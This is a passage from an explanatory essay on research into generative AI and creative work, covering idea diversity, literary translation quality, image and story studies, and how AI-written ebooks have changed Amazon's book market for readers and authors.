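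The 2023 comparison did not measure how alike the ideas were. The same four researchers and two others returned to the question in July 2026, using the same students' ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35 of the 40 ideas with the highest purchase intent came from GPT-4 and five from the students. Average purchase intent for GPT-4's ideas without examples was 46.4%, slightly lower than in the 2023 comparison. More persuasive wording doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's lead, because when GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, purchase intent rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. A separate panel found the students' ideas a little more novel, rating them 40.6% on a similar scale, against 36.7% for GPT-4 without examples and 36.1% with them.

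Terwiesch and colleagues measured variety with software that turns each description into 512 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then averaged the similarity over all pairs in a pool; a score of 1 would mean that all the texts have the same meaning. The students' ideas scored 0.22, GPT-4's 0.41, and those GPT-4 wrote after seeing examples 0.43. Most of the gap remained after the researchers had another model rewrite everything in one neutral style, so it reflects differences in the products rather than in the wording. They also reanalysed data from three earlier studies by others, on tasks such as finding new uses for objects and proposing businesses that reuse materials. The AI ideas were less varied in every comparison.

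These scores measure similarity of topic, so they aren't a substitute for ρ, which is about quality. Two desk organisers can be close in meaning while students want one and not the other. Selection depends on how widely the ideas in a pool differ in appeal, and Terwiesch and colleagues found about the same spread in all three pools, although the 2023 paper had reported a wider spread for GPT-4. Errors in the ratings could hide part of a difference, but there is no sign here that the narrower range of topics made the best GPT-4 ideas less appealing. Few people wanted to buy the students' unusual ideas in many cases, and people and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median on both novelty and purchase intent.

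Picking the best idea may be the harder problem. Girotra and colleagues cite earlier research in which no single person, expert or novice, was especially good at predicting an idea's value, and they recommend averaging ratings from about 15 potential customers. If each person rates 40 ideas, as in their survey, rating 1,000 ideas this way takes 375 people. Panels also make mistakes. In the rewriting test, different people rated the original and rewritten versions of each idea, and the two versions' average ratings had a correlation of 0.53. If rewriting didn't change an idea's appeal, a panel's average has a correlation of about 0.73 (the square root of 0.53) with the average from an unlimited panel, so panel error removes roughly a quarter of the gain from choosing among ideas.

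### Getting the variety back

Terwiesch and colleagues then tried to make the AI ideas more varied. The table shows some of their results for pools of 100 ideas. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more varied ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random student personas | 0.757 |
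| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o told to draft ideas, then make them differ | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with the plain instructions | 0.679 |
| The original GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| Ideas that GPT-4o made bolder twice | 0.575 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

Pooling ideas from several companies' models came closest to matching the students' variety, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. Variety also increased when the model was told to write as a nursing student on night shifts or a member of a rocketry club, or to propose a product that folds flat into an envelope. Stranger instructions were not reliably better. Asking for a product that fits inside a walnut shell produced more variety than the milder constraints, but asking for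 one that runs on happiness did not.

Asking for bolder ideas backfired, and after two rounds of making each idea bolder, many of the products were scented. The smaller model o3-mini kept proposing desk organisers. None of the models in these tests came out after February 2025, so the rankings are weak evidence about current models, although the methods are easy to try on any model.

The lowest score came from separate sessions that each produced a single idea, because a model that can't see its earlier answers keeps giving the most likely one. Many artists now consult the same few models separately, and each sees a single suggestion that looks fresh, with no way of knowing whether others got it too. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes an experiment in which people invented a toy from a fan and a brick. Only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique,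 compared with 100% from people working without it, and several ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

In the last of their eight studies, Terwiesch and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, generating more ideas. For each of the 200 student ideas, they measured the distance in meaning to the closest idea in a GPT-4o pool. As the pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell by only about an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478, and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711. In 2023, Girotra and colleagues had suggested that a person with a language model could list nearly every idea in a typical product category, since earlier research put the number at between 1,300 and 3,000. That would take less than four hours at 800 ideas an hour, but the later results suggest that many of those ideas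 would be near-duplicates and that some human ideas would still be missing.

### Paying people for more ideas

The accounting researcher Steven Kachelmeier and several co-authors have tested whether people come up with better ideas when paid for quantity. Their participants design rebus puzzles, which are small drawings that stand for a phrase. For example, the word "chair" near the top of a tall rectangle means "high chair". In the first of these experiments, reported in *Measuring and Motivating Quantity, Creativity, or Both* (Kachelmeier, Reichert and Williamson, 2008), people whose pay depended on both quantity and creativity ratings made fewer puzzles than people paid for quantity alone, and did not make a larger number of highly creative ones.

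A follow-up let people choose between pay for quantity and pay for both quantity and creativity. According to The Alcalde's *Need Creativity?* (2012), those who chose the creativity contract started well but soon ran out of ideas. Michael Williamson, one of the researchers, thinks they had judged themselves by the one or two good ideas they already had. But Girotra and colleagues cite research in which people's later product ideas were as good as their earlier ones. If that holds, a person who stops after the first hour gives up a small improvement. At 20 ideas an hour, a second hour raises the expected quality of the best idea from 1.87 to 2.16 standard deviations above average.

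A later experiment came closer to testing the equal-odds rule directly, because the researchers caused the difference in volume. Kachelmeier, Wang and Williamson (2014), in *The Role of Incentives in Sustaining High-Creativity Production Over Time*, gave business students 20 minutes and asked all of them for highly creative puzzles. Some received a flat $25, while others earned between $5 and $45 depending only on how many puzzles they made. Panels of students who didn't know about the payment schemes rated the puzzles, and those averaging at least 6 out of 10 counted as highly creative.

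| | Flat pay | Pay for quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles made in 20 minutes | 13.50 | 24.15 |
| Highly creative ones | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Puzzles made ten days later | 1.92 | 2.74 |
| Highly creative ones | 0.69 | 1.44 |

The quantity group's 24 puzzles included about two and a half highly creative ones. At the flat-pay group's rate of 20%, they would have included almost five. The quantity group spent around 50 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 89 for the flat-pay group, and nearly all of the extra puzzles were weaker ones. In the short run, then, each puzzle was less likely to be highly creative when people made more of them by spending less time on each.

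Ten days later, when the students came back to collect their money, the researchers unexpectedly asked them for at least one more puzzle in exchange for a flat $10. The students who had earlier earned money for quantity now made about twice as many highly creative puzzles as the others, though the numbers are small. Eight of the 27 in that group submitted two or more such puzzles, compared with two of the 26 in the flat-pay group.

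The published version, *Incentivizing the Creative Process* (Kachelmeier, Wang and Williamson, 2019), adds an experiment with a much shorter delay. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Accounting Professors Explore Unusual Turf* (2019), 63 students made puzzles for 12 minutes, walked around campus for 20 minutes without talking or using their phones, and then made puzzles for another 12 minutes. After the walk, students paid for quantity averaged 2.9 highly creative puzzles, compared with 2.06 for those on flat pay. The quantity group had also tried more unusual ideas before the walk, which the researchers think gave them more material to work with afterwards.

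Psychologists call such a break incubation. The University of Texas at Austin's *To Stoke Creativity, Crank Out Ideas and Then Step Away* describes its benefit to creative work as well established. The puzzle experiments can't show how much of the improvement came from the break, because every participant took one. They do suggest that an early burst of mediocre ideas can be useful if there is time to return to the problem. A studio that uses AI to get 100 concepts in the morning and approves one before lunch leaves no time for that, so some researchers have designed tools that deliberately slow this stage. It is also unclear whether reading 100 concepts from a machine prepares the mind as well as struggling to think of 24.

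### From a gadget to a novel

A shopper can tell from a 60-word description whether she would want a folding high heel, but a reader can tell much less about a novel from one. A book about a boy who goes to wizard school could be very good or very bad. Girotra and colleagues treat a product's value as dependent on the idea, how people develop it, and outside circumstances. Development probably matters more in art, which weakens the case for collecting ideas in bulk.

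The formula for the imperfect judge gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. Suppose the quality of a one-line premise correlates at 0.3 with the quality of the finished picture. Picking the best of 1,000 premises then raises the picture's expected quality by 0.97 standard deviations. Suppose the correlation for a rough sketch, which shows more of what the picture will be, is 0.7. Picking the best of ten sketches then raises expected quality by 1.08 standard deviations. Both correlations are invented, but they show why an illustrator might reasonably ignore an endless list of concepts and still want software that lets her rough out ten compositions in an afternoon.

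An artist who sees what is wrong with one sketch changes the next, but the arithmetic leaves this out because it treats ideas as separate draws. Novelists also change their ideas as they draft, in ways that no list of premises could suggest. Faster execution might allow more rounds of revision in a year, or it might remove some discoveries if they come from the drafting itself.

Novelty also matters more in art than in consumer products. Girotra and colleagues saw little commercial advantage in being first with a cheap product, but Baumol's one fixed requirement for a new piece of music or literature was that it not replicate an earlier one. A narrow range of topics could therefore be a serious fault in a set of short stories, even though it did no visible harm to a set of dorm-room gadgets.

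The little evidence on more artistic tasks is less favourable to AI than the product studies are. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* summarises four studies, three of them on short stories, humour and collaborative storytelling, in which AI raised average quality but reduced the number of outstanding exceptions. Whether this helps depends on how much of the work someone plans to discard. Suppose a tool raises the average story by a quarter of a standard deviation and narrows the spread by a tenth. A website that publishes every story would gain the full quarter. The best of ten stories would improve slightly, the best of 100 would stay about the same, and the best of 1,000, which is all a very selective literary magazine would print, would get slightly worse.

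## Is a work finished faster with AI better or worse?

Literary translation is a good test of whether faster execution changes a finished work. The author has already settled the plot, characters and images, so the translator's job looks like almost pure execution. Researchers can give the same pages to a person and a machine and compare the results line by line. They can also test post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft.

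### Three versions of a Vonnegut story

*Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022) compared the three methods on "2BR02B", a short story by Kurt Vonnegut. Two professional literary translators worked into Catalan and two into Dutch. Each translated half of the story from scratch and post-edited a machine draft of the other half. The systems that produced the drafts were trained on novels and were older and weaker than today's language models. Five other literary translators then reviewed the versions in their own language without knowing which method had produced each one.

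To score creativity, two researchers marked 185 places in the English where they expected a translator to have to solve a problem, such as a metaphor, a pun or a piece of slang. For each place, the reviewers recorded whether the translation reproduced the original or departed from it in a way that worked, which the study calls a creative shift. They also counted one point for a minor error, five for a major one and 15 for a critical one, and awarded "kudos" for exceptionally good solutions. The score is

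100 × [creative shifts / 185 − (error points − kudos) / 2,548],

where 2,548 is the number of words in the story. The machine rendered "Good gravy, no!" into Dutch as "Mooie jus, nee!", which is about actual gravy, and both Dutch reviewers marked it as a major error.

| Version | Creative shifts | Error points | Kudos | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, from scratch | 82 | 31 | 5 | 43 |
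| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 66 | 3 | 33 |
| Catalan, raw machine | 15 | 416 | 0 | −8 |
| Dutch, from scratch | 79 | 75 | 31 | 41 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 221 | 8 | 25 |
| Dutch, raw machine | 26 | 528 | 1 | −7 |

The reviewers' overall verdicts followed the same order. They called the version made from scratch extremely good, the raw machine version extremely bad, and the post-edited one neither good nor bad.

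In Catalan, missing creative shifts account for about 86% of the gap between the post-edited version and the one translated from scratch, and errors account for the rest. In Dutch, the missing shifts account for a little over half. A publisher can send back a translation with mistakes, but it is much harder to complain about a better phrase that never occurred to anyone. Post-editing can leave mistakes too. One character asks, "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" The Catalan machine draft kept the reference to shoes. The post-edited version removed it but also dropped the "not", so the character asks who would be happy in his place.

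Post-editing saved the translators no time on average. They spent 220 seconds on a paragraph when post-editing and 216 when translating from scratch, although post-editing took less than half as much typing. The Catalan translators saved about 16% of their time, and the Dutch ones took 16% longer. So the experiment mainly shows how starting from a machine's draft affects a translation, rather than how working faster affects it. The translators said the draft got stuck in their heads, and one compared it to a corset. They also paused less often when post-editing, and Guerberof-Arenas and Toral suspect this means they searched less hard for creative solutions. If so, some of the time spent carrying out a translation is development time, even though the author worked out the story decades ago.

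Ordinary readers were less sure of the difference. In *To be or not to be*, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral gave 223 people one version each and asked how absorbed they were, how much they enjoyed the story and how well it was written. Catalan readers found the version translated from scratch more engaging than the post-edited one. Dutch readers scored the post-edited version slightly higher on all three questions, though the differences could be chance. Dutch reviewers had found three times as many error points in that version. The Dutch readers read more often than the Catalans did, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their scores. In both languages, readers' strength of feeling for the characters did not clearly differ between versions, probably because those feelings come from Vonnegut's story.

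### Better drafts

Language models have since produced real time savings. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) had four professional translators translate parts of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* into Italian. Translating from scratch took them 116 minutes in total, while post-editing GPT-4's draft of a similar amount of text took 64. Post-editing drafts from the older GPT-3.5 took 120 minutes. The post-edited GPT-4 version scored 26.5% for creativity, compared with 25.5% for the translation from scratch.

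The score is weakest as evidence that this large gain in speed didn't lower quality. Two linguists counted the creative shifts, but the score used automatic ratings from a program called COMET in place of errors marked by human reviewers. COMET rated all four versions almost the same, between 0.83 and 0.85, so the creativity scores differ almost entirely because of the number of shifts. If post-editing had left as many extra errors as it did in the Dutch Vonnegut, this method might well have missed them.

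*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) used human judges and reached a different result. It tested extracts from poems, literary stories and thrillers, using the prompt that got the most creative translations from GPT-4o out of many tried. Professionals still rated the translations made from scratch significantly more creative than either the raw or the post-edited ones. In one story, Sally "had emerged from her book". The Catalan translator working from scratch wrote that she had lifted her head, while the post-edited version kept "emerged". Doctoral students who were also translators classified the shifts, but the translators hired for the experiment marked the errors, so some may have recognised their own sentences. The extracts were also under 200 words each. Even so, people who read both languages checked the errors, which makes this better evidence about quality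 than Castaldo's score, though it doesn't show which method was faster.

Gerrits and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 mark the errors. It found fewer errors than the professionals did in the machine translations and more in the human ones, partly because it mistook creative solutions for errors. A publisher that uses AI both to speed up its translations and to check them may therefore see no loss of quality. *Beyond Reproduction* (Zhang, Eger and colleagues, 2026) used a different model, Qwen3, to judge most of its translations of English classics into Chinese and Dutch. Human translations scored 0.246 for creativity. Only one of the 23 models tested came near that, at 0.167, and most scored around zero. If Qwen3 shares GPT-5.2's bias towards machine translation, the real gap is wider.

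The most demanding test so far is also the most favourable to AI. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared published English translations of the first 30 or so pages of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions by AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents translated, reviewed and revised the text with no human editing. Fifteen avid readers, who read at least a dozen books a year, each read both versions of two openings without knowing which was which.

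After reading whole excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. A day later, they compared the same texts in passages of about 300 words and chose the human version 522 times out of 772. Both results make sense if the AI translations were mostly adequate with bad patches. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI passages, compared with 12% of the human ones. In the AI version of Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, one character is in such a state that "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". The human translator wrote that his legs "won't do what they're told to". But the results varied widely by book. Readers chose the AI passages only 4% of the time for one novel and 88% for another, *Hooked*, where both readers agreed that the AI translation was better.

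The readers could not reliably tell which version was the machine's. Shown both, they guessed right 17 times out of 30, and in 28 cases they assumed the version they preferred was the human one. One reader took em-dashes in a human translation for a sign of AI. People's stated preference for human work is therefore a poor guide to how they will react to an unlabeled text. The choices they made passage by passage, without labels, are more informative.

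### Pictures: raters and favourites

Evidence on images is more limited, and much of it compares people with machines rather than artists with and without tools. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) asked 27 visual artists and 26 other people to imagine what abstract shapes could become and gave them two minutes to draw each idea. An image model, Stable Diffusion XL, then worked from the same shapes. For some pictures, it also received a participant's idea, such as "whale" or "bridge". Without being told where the pictures came from, 255 people recruited online rated them for qualities such as originality, vividness and beauty.

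On a combined creativity score, the artists scored 0.42 higher than the non-artists, 0.51 higher than the AI given a person's idea in a word or two, and 0.97 higher than the AI without one. The idea therefore raised the model's score by 0.46, slightly more than the difference between artists and non-artists. The small difference between the non-artists and the AI given an idea could be due to chance. But two-minute pencil sketches are unlike commissioned work, and the researchers had instructed an already dated model to imitate children's drawings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an illustrator who spends a day with a current tool.

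The best-known figures on artists who adopted AI come from the early years of its use. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than four million pictures by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted text-to-image tools posted about 25% more pictures, and each view of their work became about 50% more likely to earn a "favourite" from another user. These increases are evidence against the assumption that artists who produce more must produce worse work.

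Favourites measure market appeal rather than artistic quality, since each one is a click from a viewer who liked the picture. Dividing favourites by views keeps artists from scoring higher merely because more people saw their work, but it doesn't make the viewers good judges of drawing or composition. An artist who changes style may also attract different viewers.

Zhou and Lee measured novelty separately, using software to compare each picture with earlier ones. After artists adopted AI, the subjects of their pictures became less novel on average, but their most novel subjects became more novel. As with ideas, making more pictures can increase the novelty of the most novel ones even when the average falls. Visual style became less novel both on average and in the most novel pictures.

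### Stories of eight sentences

In the best-known fiction experiment, AI helped people only with ideas, and they wrote the stories themselves. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people online to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people online rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

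Access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings of the stories' novelty by 8.1% and of their "usefulness" by 9.0%. Usefulness included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book, so it leans towards market appeal. Raters also found these stories better written and more enjoyable, though no funnier. Nearly all of the benefit went to people who had done badly on a short creativity test, which involved naming ten words as unlike each other as possible. Their stories were rated up to 27% better written and 23% more enjoyable, which put them level with the best scorers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas.

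The AI-assisted stories were also more similar to each other. The increase in similarity was about a tenth of the range of scores among the unassisted stories, which is too small for someone reading a single story to notice but matters more to an editor with a thousand submissions.

The sameness may be avoidable. In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) reran the experiment with plots from ten AI characters of different backgrounds and tastes, and the stories were as varied as the ones people wrote without AI. The ceiling for skilled writers may not be fixed either. Ferstler and colleagues cite work by Chakrabarty and others in which readers sometimes preferred fiction by specially trained models to fiction by expert writers. Those were short excerpts, and Ferstler's own results show that readers' preferences can depend heavily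 on whether they judge a passage or 30 pages.

### When the alternative is nothing

All of these studies compare a work made with AI to the same work made without it, but sometimes the version without AI would never have existed. On July 17, 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors that *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series, contained the first final footage made with generative AI in a Netflix original. The footage shows a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Sarandos said that the effects team had finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with conventional tools, and that the show could not have afforded to make it conventionally.

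The argument is sound even if the figure is generous. Suppose the producers could spend $200,000 on the scene and the usual methods would cost $1 million. If working ten times faster cut the cost only to a fifth, they could just afford it. A specialist studio with the full $1 million might have made a better collapse, but the producers didn't have that much, so the AI version should be compared with a smaller scene or none. Sometimes the smaller scene would be better, since directors with little money have often used an offscreen noise effectively in place of an explosion. Still, a director is better off being able to choose between the two.

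The example is weak evidence about quality. Nobody made the sequence both ways, so the tenfold figure compares a real job with an estimate, and it comes from a company that gains from the tools. Sarandos said that the creators and the audience were thrilled with the result, but he offered no test of it. In a letter to shareholders that October, Netflix named two more productions. *Happy Gilmore 2* used generative AI to make characters look younger in the opening scene, and *Billionaires' Bunker* used it before filming to explore costumes and sets. The second use is closer to development than execution and may improve a series more than finishing an effects shot faster, but Netflix gave no measure of quality for either production.

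The same reasoning applies to books that no publisher would pay to translate. Some of the translators and reviewers in the Vonnegut experiment thought a machine version would be better than none, for instance for Catalan readers, while others feared that a bad one would misrepresent the author. The first view becomes easier to defend as machine translations get closer to "fine", provided that the cheap version doesn't deter a publisher who would have paid for a good one.

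### What the speed is for

A work loses less to a fast machine draft when more of it is routine. The Vonnegut translators were happy to let a machine handle the mechanical passages, and nobody has shown that readers lose anything as a result. The losses occur in metaphors, jokes and odd turns of phrase, which are more common in poems than in thrillers. Gerrits and colleagues found more creative shifts in their poems and literary stories than in their thrillers. Most books contain both kinds of passage, so a translator might do best to use a draft for the routine passages and hide it for the rest. One of the Vonnegut translators uses machine suggestions sparingly, for ideas, so as not to "intoxicate your brain".

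Skill matters because an AI draft or idea helps most when it is better than what the person would have produced alone. That was true of the weaker writers in Doshi and Hauser's study, but not of a translator with 15 novels behind her, who may spend her effort bringing the draft up to her usual standard. As models improve, they should help rather than hinder more skilled people, and they may already do so for some professionals on some books, as the readers of *Hooked* would probably agree.

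None of these experiments required people to spend the time they saved on the same work, so none tested the most attractive argument for speed. In the experiment by Castaldo and colleagues, post-editing saved about 51 of every 116 minutes. A translator who spent those minutes rewriting the flattest sentences might well produce a better translation than she would have from scratch, even from a worse starting point. But if her client cuts the fee for post-editing by 45%, roughly the share of time it saves, she earns the same per hour as before only if she stops as soon as the draft is acceptable.

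## What happened to the book market when AI multiplied the number of titles?

A novelist who finishes books twice as fast gains less if everyone else does the same, because readers don't have twice as much time to read. Experiments on single works can't detect this effect. The book market is the best place to look for it, because Amazon sells more than two-thirds of the world's ebooks and shows each one's ratings and sales rank.

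*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) uses Amazon's search pages to count new English-language ebooks in 30 categories. About 100,000 came out each month from 2020 to mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases rose about ninefold in travel, fivefold in self-help and threefold in romance, but by about 30% in literature and fiction.

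To find out how much of this growth came from AI, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. The share of new books with AI text was close to zero through 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. If people had kept releasing 100,000 books a month without AI, and AI accounted for all the rest, books with AI text would make up two-thirds of 300,000 monthly releases. The 2025 share is close to that, which suggests that AI explains most of the growth.

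The most prolific authors now publish far more books than their counterparts did a few years ago. In the January version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every book in eight smaller subcategories. The tenth most prolific author released about 20 books a year between 2015 and 2022, and more than 100 in 2025. Thirty-six authors who first published in 2024 or 2025 already had at least 50 books each. One of them had 456 books with a total of 37 ratings, and the other 35 authors' books had no ratings. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy mentions Bill Johns, who has put 445 ChatGPT-written books on Amazon and tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows. Some have never sold a copy. These writers are among the most productive in history if productivity is measured by finished works, but hardly anyone seems to have read their books.

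### Fewer readers per book, better books in the middle

Reimers and Waldfogel judged books mainly by how many people had rated them, which they call "quality" although it measures market appeal. Their main sample contains 331,360 ebooks, 160 for nearly every combination of category and month. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they checked each book in February and again in April 2026, calculated how quickly books of each age gain ratings, and projected every total to six years after release. In older Amazon data, the number of ratings correlated with sales at about 0.6 once a book had been out for seven months, so ratings are a fair but rough guide to sales. The projection is least reliable for books from late 2025, which were only a few months old and the most likely to contain AI text.

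The average appeal of books fell after 2022, and it fell most in the categories where releases grew fastest. Books with AI text had about 61% fewer projected ratings than other books from the same category and month. Their star ratings were 0.2 lower on a five-star scale, and their sales ranks, which don't depend on readers leaving ratings, were also worse.

Most of this gap comes from who uses AI. In the eight subcategories, more than 40% of the books by authors who debuted after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors. Among returning authors, the less successful ones used AI more. In 2023, AI books received 89% fewer ratings than other books overall, but only about 35% fewer when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author. The 35% difference suggests that AI made a given writer's book less appealing, but it isn't proof, because a writer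 may save AI for the books she cares least about. The gap narrowed by 2025. Authors' experience with AI did not clearly explain the change, so better models probably did.

Although the average book did worse, there were more books with a moderate readership. Reimers and Waldfogel ranked the releases in each category and month and compared books at the same rank over time. As the number of releases grew, books ranked below 200th did better, while the top 200 showed no clear change. Beyond 600th place, a 10% increase in releases was associated with about 12% more ratings for the book at a given rank. In the January version of the paper, which used narrower groups, the boundary was at 100th place, with gains among the next thousand books.

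"Top" is a broad label here, because 200 books in each of 30 categories could be as many as 6,000 a month, too many to all be bestsellers. In the January data, books ranked 201st to 300th averaged 408 ratings, compared with 2,321 for the top 100 and 113 for all books. So at least some of the improvement was among books that a fair number of people read.

### Three thousand weaker books

The average can fall while the middle improves. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 books come out in a month, and their appeal follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. AI then raises the number to 3,000 and lowers the mean to −0.5, with the same spread.

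| Position in the month's ranking | Appeal among 1,000 books | Appeal among 3,000 weaker books |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 3.24 | about 3.04 |
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.21 |
| 60th | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 500th | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The 100th-best of 1,000 books is more appealing than 90% of them, which puts it 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. When the number of books triples to 3,000 and the mean falls by half a standard deviation, the 100th-best is more appealing than nearly 97% of them, which puts it 1.83 above the new mean and 1.33 above the old one. Books near the very top become less appealing, because the bell curve thins out so fast there that tripling the number of books can't make up for the lower mean. The 10th-best, for example, gains only 0.39 from the larger number and loses 0.5. Someone who reads one or two of the month's most popular books is therefore slightly worse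 off, while a heavy reader who gets well past the 60th has more to enjoy.

This version assumes that AI makes the whole month's output worse. Alternatively, people might keep writing the same 1,000 books while AI adds 2,000 weaker ones. If the added books have a mean of −0.75, the overall mean is still −0.5, but the 10th-best book rises to about 2.39 and the 100th-best to 1.46. Adding books can't lower the quality at any rank if the existing books stay the same.

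The evidence fits the second version better. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number and appeal of books without AI text stayed about the same, and that writers active before 2023 began releasing more books in 2024. The abstract of a later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), reports that these writers kept up a stable output of books without AI text, so their extra books were the ones with it. The new title replaces "Quality" with "Usage", which better describes what the researchers measured.

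### What readers gained

Economists measure the benefit to readers as consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. A reader who would have paid $10 for a mystery that costs $4 gets $6 of surplus. A new book adds to the total when somebody prefers it to whatever she would otherwise have read or done. In the simplest model that Reimers and Waldfogel discuss, surplus per person is proportional to

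ln(1 + Σe^δ),

where δ is the appeal of each book, Σ adds up e^δ over all the books on offer, and the 1 stands for doing something other than reading them. In the example above, the original 1,000 books give a value of about 7.41. If the mean fell to −0.5 and the number stayed at 1,000, the value would be 6.91, or 7% less. With 3,000 books at the lower mean it is 8.01, or 8% more than at the start. The larger number outweighs the lower average, but three times as many books produce nowhere near three times the benefit.

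For the real market, Reimers and Waldfogel used a refined model in which readers can treat books as closer substitutes for one another than for other pastimes. Their published estimates have changed so much that they look contradictory. One set appears in *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates the paper.

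| Source | What it compares | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January version | A hypothetical long-run market with AI-era output and the market before AI | +25% to +50% |
| NBER summary, May | As many books as in 2020–22, but with the average appeal of 2023–25 | −13% |
| NBER summary, May | The actual 6.7 million books of 2023–25 and the 3.6 million of 2020–22 | about +5% |
| NBER summary, May | Output at its peak, three times the earlier rate | about +10% |
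| May revision | All of 2023's new books and only those without AI text | +0.4% |
| May revision | The same for 2024 | +3.3% |
| May revision | The same for 2025 | +7.2% |

In January, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated what might happen if AI-era publishing continued, before they could tell which books contained AI. Once they could, they asked a narrower question, which was how much readers would have lost if the AI books released in a given year had not been available. The drop from as much as 50% to 7% therefore reflects the change in question more than a change in the books. The yearly figures rose as AI books became more numerous and more appealing. In the abstract of the latest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel describe the gain as modest and no longer give the 7% figure.

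The 7% gain is measured only against the value of books released that year. Readers can also choose from everything published earlier, so the gain must be smaller as a share of the value of all available books. The estimate also depends on how readily readers substitute one book for another. Reimers and Waldfogel get 9.8% when they assume books are more distinct and 3.2% when they assume books are closer substitutes.

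Two assumptions probably make the estimate too high. One is that none of the AI books would have existed without AI, although some of their authors would have written something anyway, perhaps something more popular. The other is that unwanted books do readers no harm. The formula adds a positive amount for every additional book, however bad, so it always produces a gain, and the data determine only its size. The economics blog Conversable Economist argues that more choice among middling books is a modest gain for society if people can easily ignore the poor ones. The University of Florida (2026) describes a study in which this condition fails because too much low-quality work makes recommendation systems work less well. The study also suggests that in the long run, better tools could improve what consumers get and help professionals too.

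Still, wanting more middling books is reasonable. The blog's author reads a lot of mysteries, many of them mid-range. To a reader like that, the 300th-best mystery of the month matters more than the Booker Prize winner, and the author thinks AI could improve some of these mid-range books.

### What authors lost

Authors share what readers spend, so more books can help readers but hurt authors. If spending rises by half while the number of books triples, the average book earns half as much. This is dilution, a fall in average earnings per work when the number of works grows faster than spending on them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI on copyrighted books, the judge thought dilution could decide whether such training counts as fair use, but found that the authors suing Meta had not provided evidence of it.

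In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels and other fiction ebooks, mostly romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. A large publisher supplied daily Amazon sales figures through June 2026. The researchers obtained the full text of every book, ran each chapter through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and sorted the books by the share of passages it flagged.

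| AI text in the book | Share of books | Share of copies sold at launch | Share of revenue at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The AI shares are lower than in Reimers and Waldfogel's data partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out nonfiction and books with almost no sales. Among the books people do buy, those written with heavy use of AI rose from nearly zero percent of copies sold per quarter in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026.

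In the best-known result, the number of books selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. This comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the sample contains no books released before 2023. Books usually sell best when they are new, and every book in the sample was new in the first quarter, but most were old three years later.

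Suppose that 100 books came out every quarter, and each earned $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. A sample that included only books released since it began would contain 100 books earning $10,000 in the first quarter and 1,300 books earning $34,000 in the thirteenth. The number of selling books would have grown 13-fold and revenue only 3.4-fold, so revenue per book would have dropped from $100 to about $26, even though the market hadn't changed and there was no dilution.

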